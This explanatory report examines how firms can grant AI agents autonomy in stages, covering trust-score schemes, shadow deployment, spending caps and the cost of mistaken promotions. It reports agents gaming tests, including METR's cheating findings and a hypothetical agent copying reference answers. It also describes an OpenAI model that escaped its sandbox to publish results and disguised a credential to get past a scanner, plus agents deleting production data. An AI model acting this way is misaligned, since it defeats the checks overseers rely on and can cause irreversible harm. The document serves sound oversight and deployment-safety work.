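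The limit on the number of payments matters as much as the limit on their size. Without it, an agent stuck in a loop could make 1,000 payments of $20 and lose $20,000. The payment service, not the agent's instructions, must enforce both limits. The weekly figure is the worst loss only if somebody checks the payments each week. If nobody notices a fault for three weeks, the worst loss is $600.

Even with a spending cap, the agent could send one customer's address to another or refuse claims from people who are owed money. The firm could reduce these risks by using fixed text for each reply and letting the agent approve claims but not refuse them.

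*The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment, even of small amounts, among the uses of agents to avoid. A firm that agrees could start by having the system ask customers for missing photographs or order numbers, where a mistake wastes a little of the customer's time. Or it could schedule each payment for the following day, so that staff can still cancel it.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that the first actions be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Their example is Narya, a system that chooses preventive actions from a fixed set. Its developers measured the results in nine experiments on live services. Such evidence is rare for systems based on language models. Of the 22 the survey examined, 14 only advised people, 6 could investigate but not make changes, and 2 could make changes. Neither of those 2 had been tested in a controlled comparison in live operation.

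Giving a system limited autonomy can also leave gaps in its record. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a support agent that learns from logs of human work, then proposes actions, and finally carries out some of them. To save time, the agent may perform non-critical actions automatically while people approve the critical ones. The logs then contain human verdicts only on the critical actions, so an operator who wants to know how well the agent performs the others has to grade a sample of them separately.

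### What score should an unknown system start with?

A scheme that calculates a trust score needs a starting score for an agent with no record. The agent's permissions may depend on that score from the first day.

Sato recommends starting a new agent at 0.5 on each of the draft's five scores and calls this a neutral baseline. The value is a placeholder, not an estimate that the agent succeeds half the time. A separate low-confidence flag stays on until the agent has completed 20 sessions, and blocks any recommendation for promotion. Sato's example rules for data access also require the flag to be off, because a minimum score of 0.5 alone would admit an agent with no history.

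In Sato's worked example, a person gives the new agent level 2 of 3 before it has completed any sessions, so its first permissions don't depend on its score. An idle agent's scores also move towards the baseline of 0.5, so a bad score of 0.3 could rise to 0.4 without any new work. This conflicts with another rule in the draft, which forbids scores from rising without new evidence.

The uniform Beta prior, Beta(1, 1), also has a mean of 0.5, but it describes how likely each success rate is, giving an unknown agent a 5% chance of having a success rate above 95%. The distribution includes the uncertainty, so a gate set on the lower bound needs no separate flag. The mean alone rises quickly, reaching 0.92 after ten successes.

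Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, start every agent at 0.8. AgentCap is software that checks each action an agent proposes before a tool carries it out. It updates the trust score t as follows:

after a normal outcome: new t = t + 0.01 × (1 − t)

after an anomaly: new t = 0.7 × t

An anomaly can be a harmful result or just a request that the software denied. Three anomalies in a row reduce the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. After the second, the agent loses permission to change anything, and after the third, the software isolates it.

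| Scheme | Starting score | After 10 good results | After one bad result at the start | How it treats an unknown system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato | 0.5 on five scores | Depends on the events | Depends on the events | As unproven until it has completed 20 sessions |
| Uniform Beta prior | Mean of 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.33 | As equally likely to have any success rate |
| AgentCap | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.56 | As acceptable until it misbehaves |

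In AgentCap's example policy for a bank, sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so a new agent qualifies immediately. The main protection comes from other checks. Each permission covers one transfer and expires after 30 seconds, the agent must already have obtained permission to check the balance, and the software rejects a recipient whose details come only from untrusted text. With these checks, the attacks in two benchmarks never succeeded against agents using GPT-5.4.

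AgentCap's score therefore helps detect anomalies but is a weak measure of competence. Ten good results barely change it, but after one anomaly the agent needs 79 normal outcomes to regain 0.8 and send money again. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested starting scores from 0.6 to 1.0, and agents were isolated after two to four anomalies, depending on the starting score. They did not test whether new agents should start at 0.8. An operator who copies that number without the other checks would let an unknown system make payments.

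### Combining the methods in five stages

*Trust Before Autonomy* arranges several of these methods in order for agents that map disasters from satellite images. An agent moves up one stage at a time and moves down if it fails.

| Stage | What the satellite-image agent does | Condition for the next stage | Equivalent at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benchmark | Attempts prepared tasks, some of them unanswerable | Consistent answers, and refusals where they are due | A task battery |
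| 2. Replay | Works on past emergencies | Agreement with the maps that analysts delivered, within the service's usual tolerance | Last year's requests |
| 3. Shadow | Works on live emergencies, but nobody releases its maps | Sustained agreement with analysts across types of event | Hidden proposals on live requests |
| 4. Supervised | Sends its maps through normal quality control | Few rejections over a set period | A person approves every payment |
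| 5. Conditional | Acts alone on low-consequence parts of the work | None; any drift in results ends this freedom | Payments of up to $20 |

The stages that cannot hurt anyone come first, so a poor agent should fail before its work reaches people. The hospital's kidney model shows why a shadow stage is still useful after a system has done well on past cases.

Replay, which tests an agent on past cases, works better for disaster mapping than for refunds. Public archives contain the original requests, the images available at the time and the finished maps. The agent's map also doesn't affect the flood, while its replies in a refund case may change what the customer says next. But replay cannot show how rescue teams would have used the agent's map.

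The emergency service has to set every threshold itself. The sequence is also untested, since nobody had published a replay or shadow study of such an agent when the paper appeared. A refund desk that adopted the sequence would have to decide, for example, how many weeks of shadow mode are enough. Two weeks would give it 80 graded proposals.

### The case for releasing early

Some developers argue that a firm should release an agent before it has much of a record, and watch it closely. Bakhda, writing for HoneyHive, which sells software for monitoring agents, makes this case in *How to Escape the Eval Cold Start Problem*. A firm wants good tests before release, but those depend on examples of real use, which it gets only afterward. An agent that can run commands or use a browser can act in too many ways for anyone to list, so tests written in advance miss the failures that matter.

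Bakhda proposes that a firm release an agent once the firm can observe whether the agent stays within limits, such as spending caps and blocks on destructive actions, whether it works without loops and repeated tool errors, and whether it achieves the right result. Bakhda presents no data showing that firms which release early get more reliable agents, and HoneyHive benefits if firms follow the advice.

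The hospital trial supports the claim that real conditions expose faults earlier tests miss. But the researchers found the fault without letting the model influence anyone's treatment, so a firm can often get this benefit from shadow mode. Early release adds evidence about the effects of the system's actions, which shadow mode cannot provide.

The main objection is that some first errors cannot be undone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a limited live trial for new versions of an agent, with the old version ready to be restored. It warns that restoring the old version does not reverse what the new one did to the outside world. It suggests that shadow mode or human approval may be safer than a live trial for an agent that can change records or start other processes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a practice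 that keeps irreversible actions under permanent human approval, much as Taneja and Weber do. It promotes other actions once humans approve roughly 95% of them without changes, a threshold that the guide calls "stated, not measured".

Bakhda accepts part of this objection, since the proposed limits can block an action before it happens. The remaining disagreement is whether a firm can identify irreversible actions in advance. Without a full list of what a general-purpose agent might do, nobody can be sure that the blocks cover its worst mistakes. The case for early release is stronger for a refund agent whose only powerful tool is a payment service with a $200 weekly cap.

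## Does a good record predict good conduct at the next level?

Suppose the refund desk's agent passes all 60 tasks in its battery, and staff then correct only 1 of its next 20 live drafts. The firm lets it settle claims of up to $100 by itself. The firm is now predicting that an agent which drafted well under review will also pay well without it. That prediction depends on several assumptions:

- The record covers the kinds of request the agent will handle after the promotion, in similar proportions.
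- Nobody filled the record with requests that the agent finds easy.
- The score counts only results that the firm would accept in live work.
- The agent does as well when nobody reviews or tests it.

A confidence bound allows for luck in the sample, but it applies to the new level only if all of these assumptions hold.

### Work that the record does not cover

Suppose the battery supports a success rate of 95%, but 1 in 10 real requests is of a kind that it leaves out, such as an order that the customer paid for partly with a voucher. The firm has no evidence about those requests, so in the worst case the agent fails them all:

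guaranteed success rate = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

If the agent instead handled every uncovered request correctly, the overall figure would be 95.5%. The battery provides no evidence favoring one figure over the other. Adding more tasks of the same kinds would not help much, because even a proven 100% on the covered requests guarantees only 90% overall.

The firm can write tasks for the missing kinds of request, or it can exclude those requests from the promotion. If staff keep handling orders with vouchers, the 95% applies to everything the agent does by itself. Excluding these orders works only if the software can reliably recognise them and pass them to staff.

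The firm also has to estimate coverage. A clerk could count how many of 60 recent requests match a kind of task in the battery. If 54 match, coverage is about 90%, but with so small a sample it could plausibly be as low as 81%.

Even a test battery that covers every kind of request is not enough if their proportions differ from those in live use. The battery contains 12 late deliveries, and passing all 12 supports a success rate of only 78% on that kind of request. If late deliveries make up 40% of live requests, the agent could plausibly succeed on just 91% of live work, even if it never fails at anything else. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine-learning components, therefore models a separate failure probability for each situation instead of one overall rate.

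### New actions, longer tasks and rarer situations

A promotion usually lets a system do something it has no record of doing. The refund agent has only written drafts in live use, and an agent that drafts perfectly could still pay a customer twice because the payment service was slow to respond. Testing with a dummy payment tool can reveal some of these faults in advance, but not those that depend on how the real service behaves.

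The possible damage changes with the level of autonomy too. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, agents at low levels mainly waste people's time and mislead them with unsupported advice. At high levels, the main damage comes from unsafe changes and delays in reversing them. The survey describes this as a qualitative rule, not a measurement.

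*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides publicly reported incidents, 695 in all, into those in which a person was involved in each contribution the system made and those in which the system acted by itself between points of human involvement. All 12 kinds of failure identified in the paper occurred in both groups, but with more autonomy they took different forms and were often harder to stop or repair.

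| Kind of failure | With a person involved at each step | With the system acting by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices an error in time | A A$440,000 report from Deloitte contained invented research, which came to light after publication | A coding agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should block, and the fault reached more than 170 apps |
| The system does more than the user asked | An image tool lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph | An agent asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen |
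| Nobody can repair the result | A search assistant's false and defamatory result came back three days after its removal | An agent asked to clear a project's cache deleted an entire drive partition |

An agent's record at a level where its actions need approval therefore gives little evidence of how bad its mistakes would be without approval. However, Wang and colleagues did not follow the same agents from one level to the next, and they warn that their counts reflect which failures became public. Although 65% of the incidents involved low autonomy, this does not mean that low autonomy is more dangerous.

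Wider permissions also tend to mean longer tasks. To settle a claim, the refund agent might have to verify the customer, find the order, read the photograph, apply the policy, work out the amount, make the payment and write the reply. If it gets each of these 7 steps right 99% of the time, and any error spoils the result, it settles about 93% of claims correctly. With 50 steps, it would settle 61% correctly. This assumes errors are independent. An agent that checks its own work may do better, and one that loses track of its instructions will do worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

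Some problems appear only after weeks. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, customers persuaded an agent running a vending business to give goods away and cut prices to zero. After three weeks the business was broke. Tests made up of short, separate conversations would probably miss such a gradual decline.

A short record can easily miss rare situations. If 1 request in 500 involves a stolen account, a record of 59 results has an 11% chance of including one. The next 1,000 requests, which take the desk 25 weeks, have an 86% chance. After a promotion, an agent is therefore likely to meet situations missing from its record. For rare failures with serious consequences, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a deployment may never gather enough observations.

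### Records built from easy tasks

An agent's record also depends on who chose its tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that in open markets where AI agents accept work from people and from each other, an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Inside a firm, the agent rarely chooses its own work, but the manager who sponsors it may choose which requests it gets. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 99% of easy requests and 80% of difficult ones, and 30% of all requests are difficult, so its overall success rate is about 93%. If the gate requires 59 successes in a row, the agent has less than a 2% chance of passing on an ordinary mix of requests. If the sponsor sends it only easy ones, the chance rises to 55%. After promotion, the agent gets the ordinary mix and fails on about 1 request in 15.

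An agent's record can be misleadingly good without anyone intending it, since staff may give a new agent simple work out of caution. Logging can have the same effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that if a firm records only the actions an agent carried out, the record omits the proposals the agent abandoned and looks better than its work as a whole.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single reputation score with a set of signed credentials, each for a particular skill, such as translating legal documents. They also suggest scoring how an agent works, including whether it follows safety rules and explains its reasoning clearly, but an agent can explain a wrong answer clearly. Credentials would stop an agent from using success at one skill to get work in another, but it could still earn the translation credential on the shortest and simplest contracts. A firm that controls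 its own workload can address this more directly by drawing the graded requests at random and counting every referral and abandoned attempt.

Outside the firm, even the ratings may be worthless. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study of public registries where anyone can rate AI agents. On every registry network the study measured, one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent past a trust threshold of 90. Submitting a rating cost about 5.5 cents on one network and less than half a cent on another. *AgentValve* also points out that such a score doesn't limit how much money a buyer who relies on it could lose. An operator who accepts a vendor's reputation as evidence therefore still needs a spending cap.

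### How scoring changes the result

Two people can look at the same test runs and reach very different conclusions about an agent. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure is the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

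The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

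| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

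An operator can face the same choice on a small scale. Suppose the refund agent correctly answers all 60 battery tasks, but the firm learns from the logs that it found 6 of the reference answers in a shared folder. If the firm counts those 6 as passes, the agent scores 100% and meets the pass mark. If it counts them as failures, the agent scores 90%. If it leaves them out, 54 clean results remain, fewer than the 59 needed to support 95%.

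Excluding runs in which the agent cheated can remove the tasks that matter most for a promotion to longer work. When METR excluded such runs, it had no data left for several of its long tasks. An operator should count cheating as a failure and also investigate it separately, since an agent that looks for shortcuts in a test may do so in live systems.

Live results can make an agent look more reliable than it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting which customers or dates it covers. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat the same error if it ran the queries alone. The guide therefore recommends keeping a separate count of approvals that needed no changes. It also recommends recording problems found later against the original action. If a customer reports a wrong payment two months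 later, the firm should change that result from a success to a failure, even if the window has closed.

### What changes when nobody is reviewing

Even an accurate score may measure the wrong thing. Taneja and Weber observe that a record of approved actions measures how often failures occur under review, while the operator needs to know how often they will occur without it. In their scheme a rejection resets the count, so a successful run contains only actions that a person approved. They write that if the reviewer was catching the bad cases, the run is evidence about the reviewer and not about the agent. They know of no way to estimate the failure rate without review from the log alone.

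Suppose the refund agent proposes 100 payments, 8 of them wrong, and a clerk stops all 8. No customer receives a wrong payment, so a record based on customers' experience contains no failures. Once the clerk is gone, 8 in every 100 payments go to the wrong person or are for the wrong amount. A firm should therefore grade what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it. Those grades still depend on reviewers noticing the mistakes.

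A system that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that 12 language models distinguished tests from real use well above chance. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* states that some models can change their behaviour when they detect a test.

### Results from the field

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, by Arun Malik of Microsoft, gives the most detailed account of graduated permissions in live use. It describes agents that repair computer network faults at a major cloud provider. At level 0, the agents suggest actions and people carry them out. At level 1, they act after a person approves, and at level 2, they act first and people review the result. At level 3, they handle approved categories of fault on their own, and at level 4, they may also refine their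 own procedures.

To be promoted, the agents must meet thresholds for a minimum period on five measures: successful repairs, speed, unnecessary or incorrect actions, automatic reversals and human overrides. If failures in one category of fault exceed a limit, the agents lose a level for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to giving advice. The paper does not state the thresholds.

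Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes rather than hours. It acts unnecessarily in less than 5% of cases, and none of these actions affected customers. These are good results for a system that changes live equipment, but they do not test whether passing a gate predicts good conduct at the next level.

The paper doesn't report how many incidents, promotions or demotions there were, or the error rate at each level. It also doesn't compare the system with one that had the same permissions from the start. Other safeguards could explain the results. Before acting, the software checks that the network has enough spare capacity to lose a device, and it reverses a repair that fails a later check. Malik credits this wider safety framework for the lack of harm to customers. The 90% figure applies to well-understood faults,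 which an agent is most likely to handle well with or without a gate.

More informal evidence comes from coding agents. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, citing Anthropic's research, reports that the length exceeded by only 1 in 1,000 of Claude Code's uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. These figures show how much freedom people gave the agent, but not whether it made more mistakes as a result.

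#### The missing comparison

The most direct test would compare an agent's error rate just before and after a promotion, on the same kinds of task and with the same grading. No published study appears to have done this. The closest work, by Wang and colleagues, compares reported incidents involving different systems.

With a standard test, such a study needs about 430 graded results before the promotion and another 430 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. If the refund desk graded all 40 of its weekly requests, that would take about 11 weeks before the promotion and 11 weeks after it.

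The larger obstacle is that firms promote agents partly to save staff time on grading. If they grade less after a promotion, they lose the data that would show whether the promotion was a mistake. The Utah prescription pilot could provide a comparison if physicians keep grading a random sample of renewals after the system starts working alone.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

A case at OpenAI shows how a system can pass the available tests and still behave badly when given more freedom. The company gave staff limited, monitored access to a general-purpose model it had built that could work by itself for very long periods. The model then behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured.

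In one incident, OpenAI told the model to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. But the model followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to submit results on the public website GitHub. Its test environment was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

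In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the command because it contained an access credential. The model then disguised the credential by splitting it in two so that the scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was no longer enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result that nobody would approve.

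OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has checked it.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out. On 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

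This amounts to a demotion followed by a new promotion, and the evidence for the new promotion has the weaknesses already described. The replayed situations came from the same period of use that had inspired the safeguards, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of misconduct. OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions, incidents or missed actions there were, and it is judging its own product. OpenAI later said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a security test, had made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent.

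OpenAI sees the case as support for giving access in stages. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should start with limited use, watch closely and be ready to stop. The account supports part of this argument, since the company found the problems before giving many people access.

### Limiting the cost of a wrong prediction

OpenAI's argument is also the usual defence of earned autonomy. An operator can tolerate a mistaken promotion if each step is small, people keep checking a sample of the work, and demotion is fast.

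Published schemes do this in several ways. Bara advises teams with no past data to start by checking 20% of a system's output at the third of four levels, and to review that percentage in every work cycle. In *Soei*, people audit samples of the work at the second-highest level. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening permissions for one class of action at a time.

The refund desk can estimate how many wrong payments a mistaken promotion would lead to. Suppose staff check a random share of the agent's payments on the day it makes them, and withdraw its permission as soon as they find a wrong one. On average, the number of wrong payments up to and including the one they find is 1 divided by the share of errors they catch. If they check 20% of payments and notice every error in those, the average is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5.

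| Share of payments checked | Average loss at $100 per wrong payment | Average loss if reviewers miss half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 | $400 |
| 20% | $500 | $1,000 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $4,000 |

These averages are the same whether the agent gets 2% or 20% of payments wrong, because a worse agent is caught sooner. The firm can therefore limit its loss without knowing how good the agent is. The loss will be larger if staff check only once a week or if the demotion rule waits for several errors. Some rules also miss a slow decline altogether, as TRAP did.

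The size of a step matters as well. In the staged deployment that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes, each stage depends on a prediction about a limited period ahead. A simple version of such a prediction uses the uniform Beta prior. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next m results are also all successes is:

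(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 59 clean results, the agent has a 91% chance of getting the next 6 right, but only a 50% chance of getting the next 60 right. After 299 clean results, it has a 90% chance of getting the next 33 right. An operator who wants to be fairly sure of avoiding any failure has to expand the agent's permissions in very small steps. Even these figures assume the new work resembles the old.

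The defence also depends on people continuing to pay attention when little goes wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had routinely used the car's automated driving for months. During the 37 minutes of his fatal journey, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds. A firm that has seen no errors for months may likewise check a smaller sample or stop checking, and a wrong prediction would then do more harm without anyone having decided to accept that risk.

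### Harm that nobody can undo

Demoting an agent quickly after a mistake prevents further mistakes but does not undo the damage. In another incident in the same collection, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Checking a sample of the agent's finished work could not have prevented the deletion, and removing its permissions afterwards would not have restored the data.

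Close monitoring does not solve this either. OpenAI quickly closed the submission that its model had published, but other participants had already seen it and used its method in later record attempts. This disclosure did little damage. If the model had published customers' medical records instead, people would have seen them before OpenAI closed the page.

This is why Taneja and Weber never allow promotion for such actions. Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as making trades and sending emails, than on writing drafts. For high-stakes work, they propose permissions that last only as long as the task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval.

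Such rules work only if software recognises the dangerous action before it happens. Taneja and Weber tested theirs on a live agent following instructions from 53 published add-ons that included a prohibited kind of action. In 23 cases the agent attempted such an action, and the software stopped it every time. They also rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways without changing their effect. The software recognised an average of 52% of the rewritten commands across the eight methods, and none of those that spread the danger over several harmless-looking steps. Unlike OpenAI's model, which tried to evade the scanner when it was blocked, the live agent was not trying to evade the control.

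Permanently requiring human approval also has limits, since few testers refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Where possible, an operator should remove the agent's ability to do irreversible damage, for instance by keeping backups that it cannot access with its credentials. In the nine-second case, the agent deleted the backups along with the database.

At the refund desk, a wrong payment of $100 is a limited loss that the firm can accept for a while. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the firm cannot undo the disclosure. A good record could reasonably earn the agent permission to make small payments, while software keeps addresses out of every message the agent sends.
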